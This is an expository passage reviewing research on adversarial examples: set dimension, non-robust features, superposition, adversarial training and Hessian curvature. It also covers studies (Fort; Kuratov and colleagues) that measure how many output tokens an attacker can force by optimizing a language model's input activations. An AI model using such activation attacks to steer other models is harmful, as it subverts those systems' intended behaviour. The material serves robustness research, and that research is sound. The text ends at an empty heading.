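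To sample the set, they started from random noise, with every coordinate drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They changed this image step by step along the gradient of the class's log-probability, keeping each coordinate between 0 and 1, until the class's probability passed 90%. They repeated this from new noise up to a million times and estimated the dimension of the resulting collection of images in two ways.

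The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal components:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)²/(λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

It is 1 if all the variation is in one direction, and d if the variation is equal in all directions.

The two-nearest-neighbour estimate uses the distances from each sample to its closest and second-closest neighbours. In k dimensions, the second distance is more than m times the first with probability m^(−k), so the median ratio of the two is 1.07 in 10 dimensions and 1.0002 in 3,000. The number of samples required for a reliable estimate grows exponentially with the dimension. With too few samples, the estimate is too low, so the large values in the table below are lower bounds.

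| Network | Coordinates | Participation ratio: network's set | Participation ratio: photographs | Two-neighbour estimate: network's set | Two-neighbour estimate: photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 3,060 | 10 | at least 500 | 20 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 250 | 10 | at least 150 | 24 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | 20 | not reported | not reported |
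| CLIP, pictures of rooms and other scenes | 150,528 | over 135,000 | 20 | at least 3,450 | 45 |

CLIP doesn't have fixed classes, so its set contains the images whose similarity to a caption is above 0.6. Photographs that fit a simple caption typically reach only 0.3. The set for a caption of random letters had about the same dimension as the set for "a photo of a bedroom", and samples from both sets looked like noise.

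#### Why a large set might be close to every image

Salvatore and colleagues explain the link to adversarial examples with a simple model. They replace the set by an ellipsoid of dimension k placed at random in the d-dimensional cube. The mean squared distance from a random point to it is about

(d − k)/6 + max(0, √(k/6) − R)²,

where R is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid. The first term is the distance in directions where the ellipsoid has no extent, and the second is the distance that remains in the others. In their simulations with d = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one of full dimension. Two random points of the cube have a mean squared distance of 512.

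The result depends on the size of the ellipsoid as well as its dimension. They chose radii between 6 and 30 to match their estimate of the volume of a standard network's set. With R = 1, even an ellipsoid of full dimension would be at a squared distance of about 470. A squared distance of 50 is a length of about 7, while the changes that fooled Sutton and colleagues' networks had an average length between 0.35 and 1.47. In the model, a large set in many dimensions is therefore closer than a thin one, but still not as close as real adversarial examples.

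#### Correlation with robust accuracy

If the explanation is right, more robust networks should have sets that are lower in dimension and farther from random images. Salvatore and colleagues found both in 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0 to over 70%. A network with 43% robust accuracy had participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, depending on the class. A network with 71% had ratios of 140, 133 and 80 for horses, dogs and deer, and some of its samples for these classes were recognisable as animals. The squared distance from noise to the set rose from near zero for the least robust networks to about 600 for the sets of lowest dimension. ImageNet networks showed the same pattern.

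They conclude that high-dimensional sets are the fundamental reason for adversarial examples, but the evidence is only correlational. Nobody trained these networks to have low-dimensional sets, and a network that resists small changes everywhere would also force the sampling to travel farther from its starting point. A direct test would be to reduce the dimension by some other means and then measure robust accuracy.

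The dimension estimates also depend on where the sampling starts. With a standard network, samples that start from noise reach 90% after moving only a short distance, so they are still almost entirely noise. A million images of pure noise with 3,072 coordinates would have an estimated participation ratio of 3,072/(1 + 3,072/1,000,000) ≈ 3,063, which is very close to the figure reported for the standard network. For images with 150,528 coordinates, it would be about 131,000. If the sampling had started from photographs of other classes, the samples would have stayed close to photographs, and the ratio would presumably have been close to 10.

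Salvatore and colleagues checked that the distances don't depend much on the starting point. Across networks, the distance from photographs to the "truck" set closely followed the distance from noise and was slightly shorter. This supports the finding that the sets are close to every input, but it doesn't validate the estimates of their dimension.

In the strict mathematical sense, the dimension is the same for every network. A network's probabilities change continuously with the image, so any image inside the set can be changed slightly in any of the 3,072 directions and stay in the set. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples' variance is spread across directions, and it can fall without the set losing any directions. For example, adding ten strong patterns whose total variance equals that of uniform noise reduces the noise's ratio from 3,072 to about 40, although the samples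 still vary in every direction. The two-neighbour estimate is less sensitive to such patterns, but it is only a lower bound here. The estimates kept rising as the number of samples grew to a million, but the ranking of the networks stayed the same.

Part of the correlation may also reflect differences in confidence, because of the 90% threshold. Robust networks typically assign 60 to 70% confidence to test images that they classify correctly, while standard networks often assign 95% or more, so a robust network's set leaves out many ordinary photographs of the class. Multiplying all logits by a constant above 1 would make the network more confident and enlarge the set, without changing any predicted class or the true robust accuracy. Repeating the measurements with a threshold matched to each network's usual confidence would show how much of the correlation comes from this effect.

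### From images to language models

Image classifiers have many inputs and few possible answers, which makes it hard to study how the balance between the two affects an attack. With language models, researchers can vary both. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each into a vector of numbers called activations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^t possible continuations of t tokens.

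Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how many output tokens an attacker could determine by controlling the activations of a input tokens. The longest continuation that could be fixed in half of the attempts was

t_max = κa,

with a different constant κ for each model. Controlling only a fraction of each vector, or requiring one change to work for several texts at once, reduced t_max in proportion.

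Fort's explanation was that control over the output depends on how many bits the attacker controls. A vector of d activations in a 16-bit format holds 16d bits, and choosing one token out of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits. The last column of the table gives the ratio of the bits the attacker controls to the bits fixed in the output.

| Model | Parameters | Activations per token | Output tokens fixed per input token (κ) | Bits controlled per bit fixed |
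|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 33 million | 768 | 27 | 29 |
| Pythia | 70 million | 512 | 24 | 22 |
| Pythia | 160 million | 768 | 36 | 22 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 1,024 | 70 | 15 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128 | 16 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 105 | 25 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 43 | 49 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78 | 27 |

Within the Pythia family, the last column varies by less than a factor of two while the number of parameters grows 40-fold. But κ varies threefold across three models with 2,048 activations per token, so the number of dimensions alone doesn't determine κ.

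Replacing whole tokens gave far less control than changing activations. In the smallest Pythia model, an attacker had to replace about eight input tokens to fix one output token. This is 8 bits of input for each bit of output fixed, compared with 22 for activations. The two kinds of attack differ by a factor of 200 in κ but only 2.6 in this ratio, which Fort took as support for the explanation.

If the same ratio held for images, an attacker would need to control about 70 bits to choose among the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and each image holds 24,576 bits. That would fit how easy images are to attack, but the law doesn't limit the size of the change. It describes how much information an input can carry into the output, and a model could have a large κ and still resist small changes. Fort listed attacks of limited size as future work. Fort's experiments used random tokens as target texts, and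 the largest model had 2.8 billion parameters.

#### Later measurements

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) studied the same capacity as text compression. They searched for a single input vector that would make an unmodified model reproduce a given text with at least 99% of its tokens correct. Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 billion parameters, reproduced up to 1,568 tokens of a book and up to 792 tokens of random words. For random words, the Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters reached 72 and 139 tokens, close to Fort's 70 and 128. The 160-million-parameter model reached 65, well above Fort's 36, though the two studies used different criteria for success.

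The number of tokens depends on how predictable the text is. Kuratov and colleagues found a more stable limit in the text's cross-entropy, which is how uncertain the model is, in bits, about the text without the vector. Each model could recover a text in full if the text's cross-entropy was below that model's threshold. For Llama-3.1-8B, the vector removed about 4,900 bits of uncertainty for books, 4,800 for recent fan fiction and 4,500 for random words.

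Capacity grew almost linearly with the number of vectors, as in Fort's law. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 512 tokens from one vector and 7,168 from 16, or 448 per vector. Models with equally long vectors again differed widely: several with about a billion parameters had the same theoretical capacity but reproduced between 128 and 512 tokens, and the newer ones generally did better. A vector of 2,048 numbers in a 16-bit format holds 32,768 bits. Llama-3.2-1B used about 15 of these bits for each bit of uncertainty removed, and Pythia-1.4B used between 30 and 42. Kuratov and colleagues attribute such differences to the quality of training, but leave open which properties of a model determine its capacity.

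These models produced their text one token at a time, so each token could depend on the ones before it. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, showed that an unmodified model can also produce hundreds of correct tokens in a single pass, given two learned input vectors. Many different vectors work for the same text, and they form connected regions in the input space. *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens* (2026) examines what the two vectors encode, and suggests that a separate model might learn to predict them from the preceding text.

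## Experiments on learned features and adversarial training

The CIFAR-10 networks that Salvatore and colleagues compared all take 3,072 input coordinates, but their robust accuracy ranged from 0% to over 70%. The network that scored 0% was an ordinary one that classified 94.78% of clean test images correctly. A network's robustness therefore can't depend only on the number of inputs, and must also depend on what the network has learned.

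### Patterns that predict the class but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks are fragile because they rely on real patterns in the data that people don't notice. In the paper, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker changes every image, within a size limit, to make y·f(x) as small as possible. Training for accuracy rewards useful features whether or not they are robust.

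A feature can predict the class well even though a small change to the input can reverse it. Suppose each input consists of two numbers with independent Gaussian noise. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second number is the better predictor because its noise is smaller relative to the gap between its averages, but a change of 0.2 moves it from one class's average to the other's.

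| Classifier | Accuracy on clean inputs | Accuracy under attacks of length 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate classifier using both numbers | 98.7% | 9% |
| Classifier using only the first number | 84% | 79% |

The most accurate classifier gives the second number 40 times the weight of the first. It is fragile to deliberately chosen changes even though its input has only two dimensions, so this fragility doesn't depend on having many dimensions. Chosen changes have a much larger effect than random changes of the same size only when there are many dimensions, because in two dimensions a random change usually has a sizeable component along the second number.

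### Training on wrong labels

To test whether such features exist in photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost every label looks wrong to a person:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. For each training image, pick a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends each class to another one.
3. Change the image slightly so that the network assigns it to the target class.
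4. Label the changed image with the target class.
5. Train a new network on the changed images only, and test it on clean images with their correct labels.

If the changes worked only because of quirks in the first network, the new network would learn nothing useful about clean images. It would get about 10% of the CIFAR-10 test images right, the same as guessing among ten equally common classes. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer and broader classes.

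| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, target classes by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Accuracy is lower under the fixed rule, but the result is stronger evidence. With random targets, the change may add a trace of the target class's visible features, and Goh showed in a reply to the paper that a network can gain a small amount of accuracy from these traces. Under the fixed rule, the visible features consistently point to the wrong class. For example, if all dogs are labeled "cat", a network that learns the shape of a dog will classify clean images of dogs as cats.

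The linear classifier with copied pixels gives another reason to prefer the fixed rule. Its two copies of each pixel have weights of 0.055 and −0.045, so about 99% of the squared length of the most effective change goes into differences between copies, which carry no information about the class. With random labels, however, the attack is the only systematic difference between the new classes. Given enough images, a classifier that uses the difference between the class means as its weights would recover the original weights and so do well on clean images. Success with random labels therefore doesn't prove that the fragile directions are predictive. If the labels were swapped instead, the same method would learn the visible features with the wrong sign and misclassify most clean images.

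Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile features from the data. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until the last hidden layer of a network trained to resist attacks responded to it as it did to the original. Networks trained in the ordinary way on the altered images had good accuracy and considerable robustness on the original test set. When they made the images with an ordinary network instead, the new networks were accurate but had almost no robustness. Fragility therefore depends partly on the data, not only on the architecture or the training method.

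The explanation also accounts for attacks that carry over between networks, since networks trained on similar data are likely to learn similar features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the images relabelled by the fixed rule. The architectures that reached higher accuracy on clean images were also fooled more often by attacks made for the first network when given ordinary training instead.

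#### Replies

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collects responses from several researchers. One of them, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), describes a way to construct adversarial examples that exploit one classifier's errors rather than properties of the data. These examples fool the network they were made for but not others, and a new network trained on them does not learn to classify clean images. Ilyas and colleagues accept this result. They claim that predictive but fragile features exist and are enough to make ordinary networks fragile, not that every adversarial example uses them.

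Another reply, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, suggested that the result might be due to distillation, in which one network learns to copy another from its answers. Every change in the relabelled data came from the first network, so the second might be copying its behaviour. Ilyas and his co-authors answered that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the second can't simply be recovering the first one's weights. They argued that it could only be copying the first network's features, which is what they had claimed. They also pointed to Nakkiran's examples, where the first network's answers were not enough to teach a second one.

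All of these networks learned from labelled images, so the experiments show that the features are useful for that kind of learning. The features may not be useful to a network trained in another way, for example to fill in missing parts of a picture.

The relabelling results are compatible with the dimensional account of random noise. They help explain which directions are fragile, namely those in which the classes differ reliably but only slightly. Nakkiran's examples show that there are other fragile directions, and the experiments don't measure how common each kind is.

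### Superposition

A more recent explanation concerns how a network stores features, which are properties of the input such as "is written in French". Researchers often treat a layer's output as a sum of directions, one per feature, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present in the input. A layer with m units has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions. To represent more than m features, it must use overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. This causes few errors on ordinary inputs, because most inputs lack most features and a small overlap matters only when several features occur together.

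#### Three features in two dimensions

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give an example with three features in a layer of two units:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1), v₃ = (0.71, −0.71).

If the features have strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the layer outputs a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃. The score for each class is the inner product of this output with the class's own direction:

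- Class 1: a₁ + 0.71a₃
- Class 2: a₂ − 0.71a₃
- Class 3: a₃ + 0.71a₁ − 0.71a₂

The correct class is the one whose feature is strongest. The table shows how a change of length 0.16 turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

| | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Correct class | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | −0.21 | 2 | 2 |
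| Altered | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 2 | 1 |

The attack changes feature 3 most, although neither the correct answer nor the wrong one is class 3. Raising a₃ increases the score of class 1 and decreases the score of class 2. If the three directions were perpendicular, which would require three dimensions, each score would equal the strength of its own feature. Any change that altered the network's answer would then also alter the correct answer.

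In general, the most effective change moves each feature i in proportion to vᵢ · (v_target − v_source). If v₃ were (0.71, 0.71), this product would be zero for classes 1 and 2, so the most effective change from one to the other wouldn't alter feature 3. Both arrangements put three features in two dimensions, so the number of features per dimension doesn't determine which directions are fragile.

For larger layers, suppose that k features have random directions of length 1 in m dimensions. The squared inner product of two of these directions is 1/m on average. An attacker who changes the feature strengths by a total length of r can shift one feature's score by about r√(1 + (k − 1)/m), compared with r if the directions were perpendicular. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the shift is about 2.4r. A random change of the same length typically shifts the score by a tenth as much, since √100 =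 10. This ratio depends on the number of inputs, as in any linear model, while superposition determines the direction of the attacker's change and how far it shifts the score.

#### Experiments that control superposition

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained 30 small networks to pass 100 features through 20 units and reproduce them. They varied superposition by lowering the chance that a feature is present from 100% to 10% across the networks, because a network packs more features into the 20 units when features are rarer. To measure vulnerability, they attacked each network with a change 10% as long as the average input and compared the increase in error with that in a network without superposition. In their replication of an earlier experiment, which calculated the attacks directly from the weights, the number of features per dimension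 had a correlation of about 0.99 with vulnerability.

Changing how often features occur also changes the test inputs, so this correlation could have another cause. Gorton and Lewis therefore trained networks on attacked inputs at each level of feature rarity. These networks became more robust and had fewer features per dimension. In one comparison, the average overlap between features was twice as large in an ordinary network as in a robust one. However, the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict, which suggests that how the feature directions are arranged also matters.

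Stevinson and colleagues controlled superposition through the architecture instead. Their networks had to identify the strongest of k classes after compressing the input into m units. When m equalled k, the directions became perpendicular, and none of 1,000 attacks changed the network's answer without also changing the correct class. The next table gives robust accuracy for attacks with a limit of 0.2.

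| Units in the layer | One class per unit | Two classes per unit | Three classes per unit | Four classes per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The fall within each row is unlikely to be due to the task getting harder, even though the number of classes rises along with the crowding. The network with ten classes in five units has a robust accuracy of 87.2%, while the one with only eight classes in two units has 11.1%.

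Gradient-based attacks also pointed almost exactly in the directions predicted from the overlaps, with an average cosine between 0.92 and 0.97. Whether attacks carried over to another network depended on whether its features were arranged in the same way. When the features were unrelated, separately trained networks arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks carried over. When neighbouring classes occurred together in the data, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks carried over.

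#### Evidence from image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, with a narrow layer just before the final scores. For each attack, they used the pixels to estimate its effect on the scores of uninvolved classes, then compared this estimate with the effect predicted from the overlap between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two units in the narrow layer and 0.16 with ten. The two-unit network is an extreme case, with a clean accuracy of only 58.7%, compared with 89.3% for ten units. But strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had a similar effect without a narrow layer. As it reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

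These results show the direction in which attacks push, but not how often they succeed. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report that the transformers' robustness to attacks stayed low and roughly constant as the narrow layer changed. Ten units are enough to give ten classes perpendicular directions, so crowding in the last layer can't be necessary for fragility. Earlier layers may still have overlapping features, which the experiment didn't measure. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to make a network fragile.

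Researchers can't observe a large network's features directly, so they estimate them with a sparse autoencoder. This second network learns to rebuild each of a layer's outputs by combining a few directions from a long list. Gorton and Lewis applied sparse autoencoders to ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet, and took a smaller rebuilding error as a sign of less superposition. The error was smaller for networks that had more adversarial training. But those networks may also ignore much of the fine detail in photographs, which could make their layers' outputs easier to rebuild even if their features overlap just as much.

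They also found that a multi-step attack raised the number of active features in the last stage of ResNet18 from 126 to 351, while a single-step attack raised it only to 128. This fits the idea that an attacker combines many small overlaps. A test with random noise of the same length would show whether any unusual image has the same effect.

A different measure gave a different answer. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, calculated each feature's share pᵢ of the total activity in a sparse autoencoder and defined the effective number of features as

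F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four equally active features give F = 4, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give F = 2.6. Superposition is measured as F divided by the number of units. If superposition were the main cause of fragility, adversarial training should always lower this ratio. Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training can raise the ratio when the task is simple and the network has spare capacity, and tends to lower it when the task is complex or capacity is limited. The pattern held for several architectures on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

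This contradicts the simplest version of the superposition account, but F doesn't measure how much the directions overlap. It rises whenever activity spreads more evenly over more features, even if those features interfere less. Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to fragility, but nobody knows how common this mechanism is in deep networks generally.

### Adversarial training

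Adversarial training teaches a network to classify attacked images correctly. It looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y, θ) ],

where y is the correct class of the training image x. The inner maximisation finds the most damaging change to each image for the current weights, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed images. The two alternate throughout training, because every update to the weights may open up new attacks.

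Projected gradient descent is the usual way to approximate the inner maximisation. It takes several small steps along the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and pulls the change back within the size limit after each one. With ten steps per attack, each training update takes 11 gradient computations instead of one. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* notes that adversarial training also generally needs larger networks, because a boundary that keeps a whole ball around each image on the correct side has a more complicated shape than one that only separates the images.

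#### The cost in clean accuracy

If ordinary networks get part of their accuracy from fragile features, giving up those features should make them less accurate on clean images. Ilyas and colleagues analyzed this mathematically for two Gaussian classes. As the attacker is allowed to make larger changes, the robust classifier behaves as if every direction contained extra noise, so it relies less on directions with little natural variation.

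In the example with two numbers, adding 0.2 to both variances imitates this effect. The weight of the second number falls from 40 times that of the first to 0.6 times. Clean accuracy drops from 98.7% to about 86%, while accuracy under attack rises from 9% to 80%. This trade-off between accuracy and robustness isn't universal. Ilyas and colleagues also describe data for which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training finds an accurate and fragile one.

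#### How robust the results are

Salvatore and colleagues estimated robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a set of strong attack algorithms also used to score networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robustness. Even their best CIFAR-10 networks failed on more than a quarter of the test images under these attacks, although a change at the 8/255 limit is about a thirteenth as long as the typical distance between two random points of the cube.

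An attack also has to make different changes to fool such a network. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a 2018 experiment by Madry and colleagues, in which an adversarially trained MNIST classifier resisted attacks until the changes reached an ℓ2 length of about 4. By then, the attack was altering the digits themselves, for example by deleting part of the loop of a 9 to make it look like a 7 or a 4.

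Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo tested people as well as networks. They trained classifiers against attacks of length 1, 3 or 10 on 224 by 224 images, then attacked them with changes of up to length 30. The resulting images also changed what people reported seeing when they viewed them for up to 0.8 seconds. Random changes of length 30 had no effect on people's judgements. Like a linear classifier, human vision is thus more sensitive to chosen changes than to random ones, but the chosen changes have to be far longer than those that fool ordinary networks. This supports the dimensional account of why noise is harmless. However, the success of adversarial training contradicts the stronger claim that having many dimensions necessarily makes a network fragile to tiny changes.

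#### Whether larger networks will solve it

According to the evidence summarised by Stevinson and colleagues, larger networks tend to be slightly more robust without adversarial training. With it, robustness improves more clearly as networks grow, but mostly against the type of attack used in training. This is partly because the formula limits the size of the input changes. A network trained to resist changes of at most 8/255 per pixel has not been trained on attacks that change a few pixels completely or rotate the image.

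*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a 2018 disagreement between the AI alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky about how much adversarial training can achieve. Christiano guessed that classifying all small perturbations correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them, but that adversarial training would probably succeed with enough of both. Yudkowsky expected that no feasible amount of computing power would remove the errors. The essay treats the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues as a sign that Christiano may be right. One commenter replied that adversarial training only makes networks rely less on particular features and does not fix the underlying problem.

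## Measurements of curvature and of training paths

A network's sensitivity to small changes in its weights depends on the Hessian. The quadratic model doesn't predict the Hessian's eigenvalues in a trained network, so researchers have measured them, in networks with between 386 and 120 billion weights.

### Probing a matrix too large to store

A network with P weights has a Hessian with P² entries. For a small language model with 168 million weights, that is 2.8 × 10¹⁶ numbers, or about 113 petabytes in FP32. However, we can multiply the Hessian by a vector v without writing it down. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient g changes as the weights move along v, so two gradients are enough to estimate it:

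Hv ≈ [g(θ + εv) − g(θ − εv)]/(2ε).

*Hessian Surgery* (2026) describes an exact way to compute the product of the Hessian and a vector v, which is to differentiate the number g·v with respect to the weights, where g is the gradient and v is held fixed. This takes two backpropagation passes and about as much memory as an ordinary gradient. For ResNet-50, which has 23 million weights, computing one product over 128 images took about five seconds on an Apple processor.

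The two-gradient version depends on a good choice of ε. If ε is too large, the curvature changes between the two points, and if it is too small, rounding errors outweigh the difference between two nearly equal gradients. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, found that the largest eigenvalues of a 160-million-parameter model stood out clearly for ε between 0.0001 and 0.001. They did not stand out at 0.00001 or 0.01.

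Repeatedly multiplying a vector v by H finds the largest eigenvalue. Suppose v has equal components along two eigenvectors with eigenvalues 50 and 10. One multiplication makes the first component five times as large as the second, and five multiplications make it 3,125 times as large. The Lanczos algorithm combines the vectors from all the multiplications and recovers much more of the spectrum. It returns representative eigenvalues, with weights that show roughly how many true eigenvalues each one represents.

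Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, used 1,200 such products on a language model with 168 million weights, which let them resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/1,500,000 of the largest. The stored vectors took up about 750 gigabytes, spread over 16 GPUs.

### The measured spectrum

*Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) reports the exact Hessian eigenvalues of a network trained on MNIST, which could be calculated because the network has only 386 weights. Most were close to zero or slightly negative, and only a few were clearly positive, the largest being about 6. According to a summary by Meterez and colleagues, early measurements on larger image classifiers also found most eigenvalues clustered together, with roughly as many outliers as there were classes.

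A language model chooses among tokens, so its vocabulary plays the part of the classes. The model that Meterez and colleagues trained had a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. With batches of 1 or 64 text sequences, its spectrum split into a head of roughly 8,192 large eigenvalues and a long tail. The eigenvectors of the head lay mostly in the last layer, which computes the score of each token, while those of the tail spread over all kinds of layers. In the tail, the i-th largest eigenvalue followed a power law,

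λᵢ ∝ i^(−α),

with α about 0.65 for the Hessian. For the Gauss–Newton matrix, the part of the Hessian that remains if we treat the network's output as linear in its weights, α was about 0.96. Neither the batch size nor the stage of training changed the shape of the tail much.

Random noise raises the loss in proportion to the sum of the eigenvalues, so the exponent α affects how much damage the noise does. If α is 1, the eigenvalues ranked from a million to ten million add as much to this sum as those ranked from 100,000 to a million. If α is 0.65, they add 2.2 times as much as those in the lower range of ranks, although negative eigenvalues cancel part of it. The invented network in the earlier calculation had 100 sharp directions and a wide gap below them. The measured tail has no such gap, so directions of intermediate and low curvature can cause a large share of the damage.

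#### Negative curvature

The loss curves downwards along an eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue, so a network with such directions is not at a minimum. The strength of the negative curvature in language models remains unclear, partly because nearly all of these models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. The relevant curvature is then that of a Hessian rescaled in the same way.

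*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured this rescaled curvature in models with 43 to 787 million parameters. After the first phase of training, the most negative eigenvalue was at most a tenth the size of the largest positive one. Meterez and colleagues found negative eigenvalues as large as the positive ones with batches of 64, and much larger negative ones with batches of 1,024. They suspect the cause is neurons that are almost never active. Such neurons receive almost no gradient, so Adam divides by a number close to zero. The two groups' training also differed in that only Cai and colleagues used weight decay.

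Granziol and Juarev found very large negative eigenvalues in OpenAI's open model with 120 billion parameters. They ran only ten Lanczos steps, without knowing what data the model had trained on, and call the result "only indicative".

### The limit on step length

The largest positive eigenvalue limits the learning rate. Along one eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, let e be the distance from the minimum. The loss is ½λe² above its minimum and the gradient is λe, so a step with learning rate η changes e to

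e − ηλe = (1 − ηλ)e.

Each step therefore multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ. The error shrinks if this factor is between −1 and 1, which for positive λ requires a learning rate η below 2/λ. For λ = 50, the limit is 0.04. A learning rate of 0.03 gives a factor of −0.5, and 0.05 gives −1.5.

| Step | Error, η = 0.03 | Loss, η = 0.03 | Error, η = 0.05 | Loss, η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
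| 1 | −0.05 | 0.063 | −0.15 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.016 | 0.225 | 1.27 |
| 3 | −0.0125 | 0.004 | −0.34 | 2.85 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.0000002 | 5.8 | 831 |

Both learning rates overshoot the minimum at every step, but only the larger one lands farther away each time.

In a quadratic with many dimensions, the error along each eigenvector evolves separately, so the sharpest direction limits the learning rate for all of them. The error in flat directions therefore shrinks slowly. With η = 0.03, the error in a direction with curvature 0.001 takes about 23,000 steps to halve. In a direction of negative curvature, each step multiplies the error by a factor above 1 for every positive η, so gradient descent on the quadratic diverges at any learning rate.

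Momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new step, raises the limit to (2 + 2β)/λ. With β = 0.9 and λ = 50, the limit is 0.076.

### The edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that training usually ends up at the limit whatever the learning rate, even though under standard theory people should choose a rate safely below it. They used full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses the whole training set, so there was no sampling noise.

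In one experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 200 units learned to classify 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With η = 0.01, the limit on the sharpness is 2/0.01 = 200. The sharpness rose during training until it reached 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction with growing amplitude, as the quadratic model predicts, and about 215 steps later the loss jumped. The loss then continued to fall, with brief rises, rather than diverging, while the sharpness stayed at 200 or just above.

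Cohen and colleagues saw the same pattern in many architectures and tasks. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of a run, the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped only at the new limit. A small enough learning rate keeps the sharpness below the limit, but in one comparison training then needed 3,700 steps instead of 1,000. When they trained a VGG network, a standard convolutional design, by following the gradient in extremely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Keeping that network below the limit throughout training would require a learning rate under 0.0009. They didn't know why the sharpness tends to rise.

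#### Why the loss does not explode

*Self-Stabilization* (2022) traces the stability to the third-order term of the loss, which the quadratic model leaves out. A loss with only two weights shows the mechanism:

L(x, y) = ½yx² − cy, with c > 0.

Here y is the curvature in the x direction, and the term −cy imitates the tendency of training to raise the sharpness. Gradient descent changes the weights as follows:

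x → (1 − ηy)x
y → y + η(c − ½x²)

While x is small, y rises. Once y passes 2/η, x oscillates with growing amplitude. When x² exceeds 2c, y starts to fall, so the oscillation keeps the sharpness down. When y drops below 2/η, the amplitude shrinks again. Both y and the amplitude stay constant when y = 2/η and x alternates between √(2c) and −√(2c).

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) gives an equation for the central flow, the path that remains after averaging out these oscillations. According to *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026), the central flow is the path of steepest descent confined to the region where the sharpness doesn't exceed the limit. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives it as a formal limit of gradient descent, in which one part of the loss becomes ever steeper and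 the learning rate shrinks in proportion. These results explain why training stays at the edge, but not why it gets there.

#### Language models

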